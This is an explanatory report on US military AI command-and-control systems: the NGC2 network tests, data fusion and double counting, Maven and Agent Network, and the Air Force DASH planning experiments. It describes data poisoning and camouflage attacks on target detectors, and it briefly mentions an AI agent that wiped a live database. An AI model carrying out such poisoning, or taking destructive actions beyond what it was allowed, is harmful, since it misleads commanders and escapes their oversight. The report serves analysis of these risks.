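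In July about 10,000 soldiers from the division took the system to Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert for Project Convergence Capstone 6. Ellis told Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that the shared picture of where friendly soldiers were and where the enemy seemed to be worked best. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that hardware overheated, that connections failed fairly often and that some applications did not show all the data they needed. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets, and the whiteboards also served as a backup when the connection failed.

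Simulators added messages from imaginary neighboring units to create realistic traffic. Their director, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, hoped to have a fuller model of jamming and other "non-kinetic" effects by the next experiment, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026). The July simulation therefore tested the network's ability to handle large volumes of data better than its ability to withstand an attack. A desert training area also could not reproduce the distances in the Pacific. I Corps, the next headquarters due to receive the system, would probably depend more on satellites there.

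The U.S. Army nevertheless declared NGC2 "ready to scale" on July 29 in its announcement *Army leaders* (2026). In the same announcement, Ellis called it "functional but not optimized", which fits the test results better. Three weeks later, GAO found that the Army still lacked a detailed fielding schedule and a full cost estimate.

### The September 2025 security memo

Soldiers can notice jamming, but an intruder inside the network might read or alter its data for months without anyone knowing. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, warned in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as very high risk because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access."

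Chiulli's reasons were basic. According to the memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and the Army could not verify that the software was secure. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

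The Army did not dispute that the problems had existed but said it had mitigated several of them, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for ranking and fixing vulnerabilities. Anduril called it an "outdated snapshot". Palantir, one of Anduril's partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but many of Chiulli's complaints concerned access across the whole system and applications from other companies.

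A prototype only a few months old will have flaws, and a security review is meant to find them early. But missing access controls and logs are harder to excuse than bugs because these features are part of a system's basic design. By the summer of 2026, the Army was scanning each application's code before admitting it and while it was in use. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it, according to an officer cited in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). These are real improvements, but the accounts come from the Army itself, and its evaluators still planned to examine the system's vulnerabilities in later tests.

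Security measures also have to be usable in combat. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the companies to let soldiers log in once and to run the other checks in the background.

### The case against a universal network

Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, had argued in 2021 that the Pentagon was pursuing the wrong goal. In their Breaking Defense article *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, they wrote that an enemy able to contest the radio spectrum would probably prevent perfect connectivity. They thought the failure of "network-centric warfare", a similar project in the 2000s, should have discouraged the Pentagon from trying again to see and control an entire theater. Only some of the military's equipment is useful in any one situation,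 so connecting all of it would waste money.

Clark and Patt wanted commanders to adapt to whatever communications they had. A commander could take charge of the forces still within reach and use software to find new ways to combine them. They called the aim "optionality". A commander with several workable plans can switch to another when a link fails, and the enemy has to prepare for all of them.

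Their title also referred to a political point. They argued that China was gaining territory and influence through actions short of war and might never present American forces with a large set of targets. A network designed to deliver massed firepower would do little to stop those gains.

A year later, the Department of Defense strategy answered much of the technical objection by planning for broken links and calling for the removal of single points of failure. But it also called for "universal and continuous information sharing", which is close to the ambition Clark and Patt had criticized. Clark and Patt (2022) repeated that the military had neither the time nor the money for universal interoperability, and urged it to focus on the problems regional commanders already faced.

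The 2026 exercises partly support each side. NGC2 rerouted data around jamming, and Ellis credited it with allowing the division to spread out its command posts, which makes them harder to find and destroy. But widely spaced headquarters rely more on the network connecting them, and the opposing force's success with partial jamming suggests that a commander may not know how much of that network still works. None of the exercises addressed the political objection, because they all rehearsed a large battle.

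The Pentagon has moved toward its critics on the technical question. In *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2*, Clark and Patt later credited it with making progress by connecting particular systems for particular tasks instead of waiting for universal standards. They also thought software-defined radios were removing the old obstacle, and that the harder job now was getting data from different sensors into a form a computer could use. The Army still wanted to spend more than half of its $3.3 billion NGC2 request for fiscal 2026 on the transport layer, but radios for whole divisions are expensive even when the engineering is well understood.

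## Fusing data into one picture

Once reports get through the network, software has to work out what they describe. Three reports of a missile launcher might mean three launchers or one launcher seen by three sensors. Data fusion combines reports from several sensors and databases into one estimate of what is where. That estimate can be better than any single sensor's, but fusion can also make weak evidence look strong.

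### From separate reports to a track

Suppose a drone's camera, a ground radar and a radio receiver all pick up a vehicle that may be a mobile missile launcher. Fusion software would handle their reports in roughly five steps, most of which appear in the survey by Castanedo (2013), *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques*:

1. Align: the software converts the reports to a common format, map grid and time. If the radar's report is 30 seconds older than the camera's and the vehicle is moving at 15 meters per second, the two positions will be 450 meters apart even if both sensors are perfectly accurate.
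2. Associate: it decides which reports concern the same object.
3. Track: it estimates the object's position and speed, and updates them with each new report.
4. Classify: it compares the object's shape, movement and radio signals with those of known types.
5. Attach a confidence: it estimates how likely the classification is to be right and how far off the position may be.

Association is often the hardest step. If *M* objects appear in each of *n* images, there are (*M*!)<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways to link them from one image to the next. Five vehicles in three images can be linked in 120², or 14,400, ways, only one of which is correct. A wrong link causes errors in later steps, because the software may then calculate one vehicle's speed from the positions of two different vehicles.

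The simplest method matches each report to the nearest known object, which works badly in a crowded area. Li (2026) describes two alternatives in *State Estimation*. One updates an object's track with a weighted average of all the reports that might belong to it. The other, multiple hypothesis tracking, keeps several possible matches until later reports show which one is correct. A commander who wants an answer before those reports arrive may have to accept a less certain match.

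To track an object, the software predicts where it should be and then corrects the prediction. Li gives the example of an airplane that was in Shanghai an hour ago. Someone who knows only that it is an airplane can place it somewhere in East Asia, while someone who also knows that it has been heading west can place it around Wuhan. When a new measurement arrives, the software moves its estimate part of the way toward it:

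new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The weight *K* depends on how accurate each figure is. Suppose the software predicts that the launcher is 2,000 meters along a road, with a typical error of 100 meters, and the radar measures 2,100 meters, with a typical error of 50. Then *K* is 100² / (100² + 50²), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 2,080 meters. Its typical error is about 45 meters, smaller than that of either figure alone. This improvement depends on the two errors being independent.

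Software can then infer what a group of objects is doing, for instance that four vehicles parked together are a missile battery preparing to fire. The accuracy of these inferences depends on the accuracy of the tracks and labels they start from.

### Where machine learning comes in

Tracking relies largely on equations that engineers used long before the current AI boom. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, matters most in classification. A computer vision model trains on images in which people have marked and named the objects. Given a new image, it draws a box around each object it finds and gives the object a label and a confidence score. Someone still has to check those scores against real results, because labels scored 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time.

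AI models are attractive mainly because of the volume of images they can handle. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's satellite imagery. Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and computer vision models marked possible targets for analysts to check. A former Maven official said that large language models, which work with text, can also look for patterns across thousands of these detections.

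Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began. A commander can't tell from that figure alone how likely a particular detection is to be right, because that also depends on how often the model raises false alarms and how common the target is.

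### What a detection is worth

Suppose 5% of the vehicles in an area are missile launchers. A sensor flags 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 10% of the other vehicles. Among 1,000 vehicles, it flags 45 of the 50 launchers and 95 of the 950 others. A flagged vehicle therefore has a 45 in 140 chance of being a launcher, or about 32%.

A second sensor with the same error rates then examines the 140 flagged vehicles. If its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, on average it flags 40.5 of the 45 launchers and 9.5 of the 95 others. A vehicle that both sensors flag has a 40.5 in 50, or 81%, chance of being a launcher.

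The calculation is simpler with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

Here each independent detection multiplies the odds by 90/10, or 9. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 9 to 19 after the first detection and reach 81 to 19 after the second. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting figure, known as the base rate.

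| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Chance after one detection | Chance after two independent detections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

The same sensor can be useful in one search and nearly useless in another. If analysts have good reason to suspect a particular site, one detection there may be convincing. But suppose software detects 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 10% of other vehicles. If it scans 100,000 vehicles across a province to find ten launchers, it will flag about nine launchers and 9,999 other vehicles. Automation makes it easier to search more ground, much of which will contain few targets.

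Failing to find a launcher is also evidence. If the second sensor examines the vehicle and doesn't flag it, the odds fall by a factor of nine and the chance that it's a launcher returns to 5%. The software therefore has to record where sensors looked and found nothing, or it will count only the evidence in favor of a target.

### Counting the same report twice

Suppose the second report repeats the first. It adds no evidence, so the true chance is still 32%. But software that treats the reports as independent will show 81%. A commander who attacked 100 vehicles with that rating would expect 19 of them to be the wrong targets, but about 68 would be. A third report that repeated the first would raise the displayed figure above 97%.

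Software that fuses data can mistake a repeated report for new evidence, an error that *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) calls "double counting" or "rumor propagation". It happens when data circulates back to the unit that sent it. For example, a company might report a launcher to its brigade, which adds it to a shared picture and sends the picture to everyone. If the company's software reads that picture as a separate source, it will treat the company's own report as confirmation. Sending a message over two radio links, a sensible precaution against jamming, can cause the same error if the software doesn't recognize the copies as one message.

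A single central computer could avoid much of the problem by collecting every sensor's raw data and counting each item once. Castanedo notes that this arrangement is best in theory if the software aligns and matches the data correctly and transfer times are negligible. But sending raw data takes a lot of bandwidth, which a jammed network may not have, so military units will often have to fuse data locally and share their conclusions.

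The exact method for avoiding double counting is to track where each piece of information came from, as *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains. If two reports rest on the same observation, the software counts it once. This requires a record of every exchange, which is hard to keep when many units are sharing data and some links fail.

A cruder method, covariance intersection, assumes that two estimates might share errors, so it does not increase confidence just because they agree. Suppose two reports put a vehicle in the same place, each with a typical error of 50 meters. Ordinary fusion would reduce the error to about 35 meters, whereas covariance intersection would leave it at 50. That is correct if one report copies the other, but too cautious if they are independent. Funk and colleagues therefore use knowledge of which errors are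 shared to get a tighter estimate. Li describes a version that separates the independent part of each error from the part that the sources may share.

### Old records, decoys and poisoned data

Recording the source of each report does not help if the source itself is wrong, often because its records are out of date. A truck that can drive at 10 meters per second in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 1.1 square kilometers after one minute, and 113 square kilometers after ten. Tracking software can allow for this by widening its error estimate as a report ages.

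A building is harder to handle because it stays in the same place while its use can change. A database entry that labels it a barracks can still give its exact location years after the soldiers have left, and new imagery may confirm only that the building still exists, so someone has to check the label again. The age of targeting records became an issue after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

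*Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), by the Pentagon's inspector general, found weak checks on some of the data in Advana, a repository that collects data from 437 systems. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the Defense Department's secondary name since September 2025.) The office running Advana had no general checks that incoming data from nonfinancial systems was accurate and complete, and it did not automatically tell the owners of those systems when a transfer went wrong. The inspector general recommended a banner warning users about possible errors wherever the office decided not to add the required controls.

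The audit is limited evidence about targeting. Advana mainly holds business, logistics and readiness data, and the auditors tested the safeguards but did not check whether the data was accurate. Users of the three systems they examined closely had built their own checks. The audit's findings could become more relevant to targeting, though, because the Pentagon is separating Advana's financial functions from a new War Data Platform for warfighting and intelligence missions, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Checks on format and acceptable values would also miss a record that was correct when entered but is now out of date.

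An enemy can also supply false data by spoofing, which means sending a fake signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, such as a false GPS position or a fake ship identity. If an enemy spoofs a drone's navigation, the drone's camera may work perfectly while everything it reports appears in the wrong place on the map.

Fusion can expose some deception. An inflatable decoy tank may look right to a camera, but it has no hot engine for an infrared sensor to detect. A better decoy can fool both sensors. In the earlier example, suppose half of the first sensor's 95 false alarms are such decoys. The second sensor will flag all of them, along with about five of the other false alarms. The chance that a vehicle flagged by both sensors is a launcher is then only about 44%.

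Camouflage can be designed to fool detection software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns that cut one detector's score from 99.5% to 38.2%. For that test, the researchers pasted pictures of camouflaged vehicles onto new backgrounds, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the patterns would work when painted on real vehicles in the field.

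Data poisoning corrupts a model before anyone uses it. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something false, such as that a launcher with a particular marking is a civilian truck. The model may pass its tests if none of the test images contains the marking. Adding more drones that run the same model would not help, because they would all make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

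Preventing this depends on controlling who can change the data. DoW OIG found that 26 of the 29 Advana users with the most powerful access did not have accurate and complete forms justifying that access. The auditors did not report that any of these users had tampered with data. The Congressional Research Service has also raised data security as a question for Congress.

### Image recognition in unfamiliar conditions

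A model can also fail without interference if the images it receives differ from its training images. Militaries publish few test results for the systems they use, but researchers have recently tested similar methods on military vehicles. Several of these studies come from TNO, a Dutch research organization.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without added camouflage. They tested it on vehicles hidden by foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is designed to defeat several kinds of sensor. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding, naming and accurately outlining objects, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. They also added altered pictures to the training set, some with black bars and others with camouflage drawn by an image-editing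 AI.

| Training images | Score without camouflage | Score with camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Photographs plus pictures with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 |
| Photographs plus AI-drawn camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 |

The AI-drawn camouflage recovered a little under half of the loss. It worked well for foliage and netting, which the editing model could draw convincingly. It lowered the score for multispectral camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9 until the researchers gave the editing model real examples to learn from. The method therefore works best when someone knows what the enemy's camouflage will look like. The test used only 303 camouflaged images, mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were still easy to see. The detector mostly had trouble telling similar vehicle types apart.

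Results can also vary widely within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) gave a public model 289 images of vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It classified 81% correctly in the first video and 88% in the third, but only 45% in the second, a failure that an average across the three would hide. They point out that testers can't try every possible image, and that buyers of an outside company's model may know little about its training data. They also tested software that sorts a model's results into groups and describes what the images in each group have in common. The software could pick out artificial disturbances in photographs of dogs, but its descriptions of military images overlapped, and they concluded that it could not yet replace human testers.

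Small objects seen from the air are even harder to detect. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. None scored above 10% on small objects from the air. The scoring was strict, and detectors sometimes lost points for leaving a gun barrel outside the bounding box. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5% to 27.1%, on a more lenient measure, but lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9% to 18.9%. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

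Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory report the same weakness in aerial vehicle detectors, which become less accurate when roads, lighting or image resolution change (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*). Training on AI-generated images of the new area improved the detectors' results by 4% to 23% compared with training only on the original images.

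None of these tests measured the Pentagon's models, which may have far more military images to learn from. The studies are better evidence that a score from one setting may not apply in another. Fusion software uses such scores to decide how much weight to give a detection. Suppose that in new terrain the sensor in the earlier example detects only 60% of launchers and wrongly flags 20% of other vehicles. Each detection now multiplies the odds by three instead of nine. Two independent detections raise the chance from 5% to only 32%, but software using the old error rates will still show 81%.

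### Data that cannot be shared

Secrecy rules may prevent an ally's data from reaching the American fusion system. If an ally's sensor has examined the suspected launcher and found nothing, the system may never receive that report, which could bring the estimate back down from 32% to 5%.

Command and control data tends to be highly classified because it can reveal where forces are and how the United States obtained its information. The Army memo about users who could open every application shows the danger of too little control, but GAO found that overly restrictive classification was a significant obstacle to sharing. The military departments can decide how secret their data is, but that authority doesn't let them move it between classification levels. Officials said this limit caused some of the longest delays.

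The label "not releasable to foreign nationals", or NOFORN, keeps information from every ally. Officials told GAO that one NOFORN database was critical to cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but the label bars Australia and the United Kingdom from seeing it. Such a label can be hard to change once applied, even if it was too strict from the start or officials agree that sharing would serve American interests.

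Sharing is also difficult within the US government. The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department use different data standards, and the agencies' own security rules often prevent them from sharing data with the wider department. Hiding a report's origin to protect an informant or a sensor can make double counting more likely, since the fusion software may not recognize two versions of the same report. A code that identifies the original observation without revealing its source could help, if the agencies agreed on one.

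Separate agreements between the United States and each ally are not enough for a coalition to share data. Combatant command officials said that even if the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, those two countries can't join the same data-sharing network unless they also have an agreement with each other. The United States also has little influence over the data standards its allies choose. The team coordinating CJADC2 told GAO that such problems were beyond its authority.

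An earlier DoD OIG report, *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025), found that the Pentagon still shared classified information through many separate networks with individual partners. The Air Force was developing a common network but had not clearly defined what the first usable version had to do. The plan was to protect each piece of data with labels that determine who may see it, instead of relying mainly on barriers around a whole network. However, the Pentagon had no standard for labeling data on the networks it shared with allies. A common standard would let software release data quickly, but the software would also enforce any label that was too strict.

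The Pentagon approved a standard way to assess the risks of these networks in March 2025, and officials agreed to develop the missing labeling rules. AI may also help allies get data sooner once officials are allowed to release it. According to CSIS, Maven includes a tool that tracks disclosure rules, processes requests and sends approved material to allies, with a language model to help users search the policies. Governments would still have to negotiate the agreements that permit the sharing.

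## Software that ranks options and proposes plans

A decision-support system ranks, matches or proposes options for acting on the fused picture and leaves the choice to a person. The Pentagon's main one is the Maven Smart System, and the Air Force has been testing newer tools against its own officers since April 2025. In one test, software mistakenly proposed infrared-guided weapons for cloudy weather. In another test two months later, the best tool's plans were usable about twice as often as the officers'.

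### Between a display and an autonomous weapon

A plain display, such as a map of four enemy vehicles, shows information without recommending anything. If the software also recommends that a particular aircraft attack the northernmost vehicle first, it is decision support. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

A useful test of whether software only supports decisions is what happens if the person does nothing. Decision-support software takes no action until someone approves a proposal. Software that acts unless someone stops it in time is much closer to an autonomous weapon, even if an officer is watching the screen and the code that ranks the targets is identical.

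Accounts of the Air Force's work differ on how much decision-making to hand over to software. After an early coding sprint, Colonel Christopher Cannon was pleased that some teams had written software that "made the decision for the human", according to Joint Base San Antonio. Breaking Defense's later article *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts reports and plans, not an AI commander that orders the use of lethal force.

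Decision-support software has many uses. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London think tank, lists several within targeting alone, including spotting objects, estimating civilian damage and assessing a strike afterward. The level of automation varies among these uses. The software can also support decisions outside targeting. CSET, for example, examined how it could help resupply Army artillery units with ammunition.

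### Deciding what comes first

Prioritizing software scores each possible task and sorts the tasks by score. Suppose a commander values destroying a missile launcher at 100 points and destroying a supply truck at 20. Sensors have found one vehicle with a 32% chance of being a launcher, as in the data fusion example, and another with a 95% chance of being a supply truck. The software multiplies value by probability, giving the suspected launcher 32 points and the suspected truck 19, so the suspected launcher ranks first even though it is probably something else.

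Suppose the commander also subtracts 50 points for hitting the wrong vehicle. The suspected launcher's score falls to 32 − (0.68 × 50), or −2, and the truck's falls to 16.5, so the truck now ranks first. But if a second sensor raises the chance of a launcher to 81%, the suspected launcher's score rises to 71.5. The best use of the next few minutes may therefore be to send a drone for another look, an option that a list of attacks alone would omit.

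A target's priority also depends on how long it will stay in place. A launcher that may drive away in ten minutes can deserve attention before a more valuable bridge that will still be there tomorrow.

The Air Force calls a broader version of this job "Perceive Actionable Entity". Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the software works out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable toward a given unit or object. The action may be an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies.

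### Matching weapons to targets

Once a commander knows what needs doing, someone has to match the available forces to the tasks. Suppose two missiles are approaching and a defender has two interceptors, A and B, which have these chances of stopping them:

| Interceptor | Missile 1 | Missile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The defender has to fire one interceptor at each missile. An obvious method is to take the best single match first, which sends A against missile 1 and leaves B to face missile 2, which it usually fails to stop. On average this assignment stops 0.9 + 0.3, or 1.2, missiles. Sending A against missile 2 and B against missile 1 stops 0.8 + 0.8, or 1.6, because the chance of stopping missile 1 falls only from 0.9 to 0.8 while the chance of stopping missile 2 rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

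That comparison treats the missiles as equally dangerous. If missile 1 is heading for a city and missile 2 for an empty runway, the defender might count stopping missile 1 as ten times as important.

| Assignment | Missiles stopped on average | Score if missile 1 counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| A against missile 1, B against missile 2 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| A against missile 2, B against missile 1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

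The best assignment has changed although the interceptors and missiles are the same. It changes once missile 1 counts more than five times as much as missile 2. The result also depends on the rule of one interceptor per missile. Without that rule, the defender could fire both interceptors at missile 1, which would then get through only 2% of the time. That assignment would score 9.8, higher than either one in the table, but no interceptor would be fired at missile 2.

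An "optimal" answer is therefore optimal only for the values and rules that someone entered beforehand. A commander may have chosen them carefully, or a programmer may have left a default in place. Nobody is likely to reconsider them during an attack that lasts a few minutes. The probabilities can also be wrong. If jamming cuts B's chance against missile 1 from 0.8 to 0.3, the assignment that looked best stops only 1.1 missiles on average, fewer than the obvious assignment.

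Software is useful for ranking options because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Ten interceptors can be paired with ten missiles in more than 3.6 million ways. A computer can find the best pairing almost at once, whereas a person under pressure will probably take the obvious matches first.

Real matching problems involve more than pairing a weapon with a target. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Captain Steven Mohan, an Air Force battle manager, described needing a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them. He said finding all of these together is "a very slow process".

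### Building, comparing and monitoring plans

A course of action includes the chosen weapon and everything it needs. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the recent experiments, gave the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs different help from tankers, spy planes, cyber units and aircraft that suppress air defenses. Software can work out many such combinations and keep the unused ones available in case the situation changes.

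Comparing the plans raises the same issue as matching, with more values to set. One plan may be fastest, another use the least fuel and a third put the fewest aircrew at risk. Software can combine these measures into one score, but staff then have to decide how many minutes of delay to accept to put one fewer aircraft in danger. Showing the plans side by side avoids that calculation but leaves the commander more work.

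Advocates of planning software hope it will improve decisions as well as speed them up. An article published by the Belfer Center at Harvard argues that AI agents could account for constraints in every domain and reduce both groupthink and the habit of telling superiors what they want to hear. The hope of reducing these two problems is reasonable up to a point, because software has no career to protect. But staff who share an assumption may build it into the data or the scoring, and every plan will then reflect it.

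Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army is more doubtful. His *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental U.S. Army tool that generates courses of action, and warns against relying too much on numerical measures. War involves uncertainty that such measures miss. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, COA-GPT's developers have found it difficult to communicate a commander's intent to a machine, so they let leaders draw on a shared map to make their meaning clearer. An order to "secure the bridge", for example, could mean keeping it intact for friendly tanks or just keeping the enemy off it, and a plan to shell the bridge would satisfy only the second meaning.

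After an operation starts, software can compare incoming reports with the plan's assumptions. If the plan requires an enemy radar to be off the air by 6:00 and a sensor still picks it up at 6:10, the software can warn the aircraft that were due to fly past it. Judging whether the whole operation is working is harder. A program can easily count destroyed vehicles, but the count doesn't show whether an enemy brigade can still fight. Gallitelli cites the "body count" that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used in Vietnam as an example of this mistake.

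### The Maven Smart System

Maven combines most of these jobs in one platform, and CSIS gives the main public account of how it works. Project Maven began in 2017, after American drones had for years recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon after. "Maven" still refers to the whole program, including its computer vision models. The Maven Smart System is the software through which commanders and their staffs use those models and many other sources.

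A strike planned in the system goes roughly like this:

1. The software puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map.
2. A computer vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst checks the label.
3. The user selects the target. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike.
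4. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors' feeds.

Maven cuts out much of the "swivel chair" work between these steps, in which staff copy information from one system to another. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had required eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems by September. Removing the transfers between systems saves time and prevents copying errors, but it also removes some occasions when another person would have looked at the target.

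Large language models handle more open-ended requests. Analysts can ask them questions in ordinary English, including requests for possible courses of action or help interpreting the enemy's intentions. Palantir's documentation describes one tool for analyzing uploaded documents, another that provides assistants with access to the military's own information, and a third for building new functions without writing code. Anthropic had supplied the language model behind such tools, but a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 put its future role in doubt.

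Much of this evidence comes from Palantir, the supplier. CSIS drew on the company's unpublished documents and on public demonstrations, which are better evidence of what the software is designed to do than of how often it works correctly. In a 2023 demonstration of features that Palantir planned to build, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several plans and sent parts of one forward. Public accounts list the factors that a user can compare in step 3 but don't explain how the ranking algorithm weighs them, and the interceptor example shows how much those weights can matter.

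The number of Maven users has grown quickly. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract was to extend the system to thousands of people at five combatant commands. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS projected a total of roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* that Poland is buying it in a $300 million deal.

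Two agencies had split responsibility for Maven since 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, produced the computer vision models, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for the software licenses and managed the text tools. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the digital office to take over oversight of the Maven Smart System within 30 days and made the system a program of record. In his memo, he called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy" for CJADC2 and asked officials to consider a permanent CJADC2 program office to run Maven. The decision makes Maven harder for later Pentagon leaders to drop, but it does not establish how accurate the system's recommendations are.

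### Agents that look for options

Maven's users mostly start with a target or a question, but Agent Network, a set of tools the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is meant to start without one. An AI agent is software that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, such as searching databases, comparing the results and drafting a proposal. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and present options to commanders within seconds. The digital and AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project's contractors include Palantir and the newer company Lumbra. MeriTalk reports that the network will also support operational planning and "predictive targeting".

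According to the announcement, the network will not select or strike targets autonomously and commanders will make every decision, which would make it decision support. But an agent that scans thousands of reports and presents three options has already filtered out nearly everything else. The commander can reject any of the three, but will probably never know if the agent left out a good one.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several concerns, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. Sikka argued in 2025 that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, the small unit of text it handles, so it can't reliably get a task right if the task requires more computation than that. The argument is weaker against agents than against a model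 working alone, because an agent can break a task into many steps or pass the arithmetic to ordinary software. A matching problem with ten interceptors, for instance, should go to a conventional optimization program, and the language model only needs to set it up correctly.

Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and edits a publication about agents, said he took their speed seriously because he had watched them compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. But he also pointed to a company whose agent had wiped a live database. In his view, the danger comes from a confident agent that runs without limits, records or a responsible person. A Defense Department intelligence security official, who did not work on Agent Network, said that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge. The official thought governing all of them would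 be nearly impossible.

Records would help with both problems. If the Pentagon logged what an agent searched, which options it discarded and why, investigators could at least reconstruct how it reached a bad recommendation. The announcement promises testing and oversight in general terms. The Air Force will also need new doctrine, training and permissions for using agents, according to Tucker (2026) in *Will airmen trust AI?*.

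### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best public evidence on planning tools comes from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, small teams of programmers, most of them from private companies, wrote software for one part of a battle manager's job. Military crews then tried it in simulated combat. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, so each sprint covers a small part of it.

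| Event | Participants | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Five software teams; US and Canadian battle managers | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | Crews with software decided seven times faster | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Seven software teams; US battle managers | Match weapons to targets | Software responded in under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with humans |
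| DASH 3, September 2025 | Seven software teams; US, Canadian and British operators | Generate courses of action | Under 1 minute for software, about 19 minutes for humans | Best software 97% viable, humans 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Seven software teams; Air Force and Space Force crews | All three tasks in sequence | One captain estimated five or six tasks in the time of one | No shares in the official account |
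| DASH, July 2026 | Company software teams; a mixed crew under a Space Force leader | Recommend actions and generate plans | No figures in the official account | No figures in the official account |

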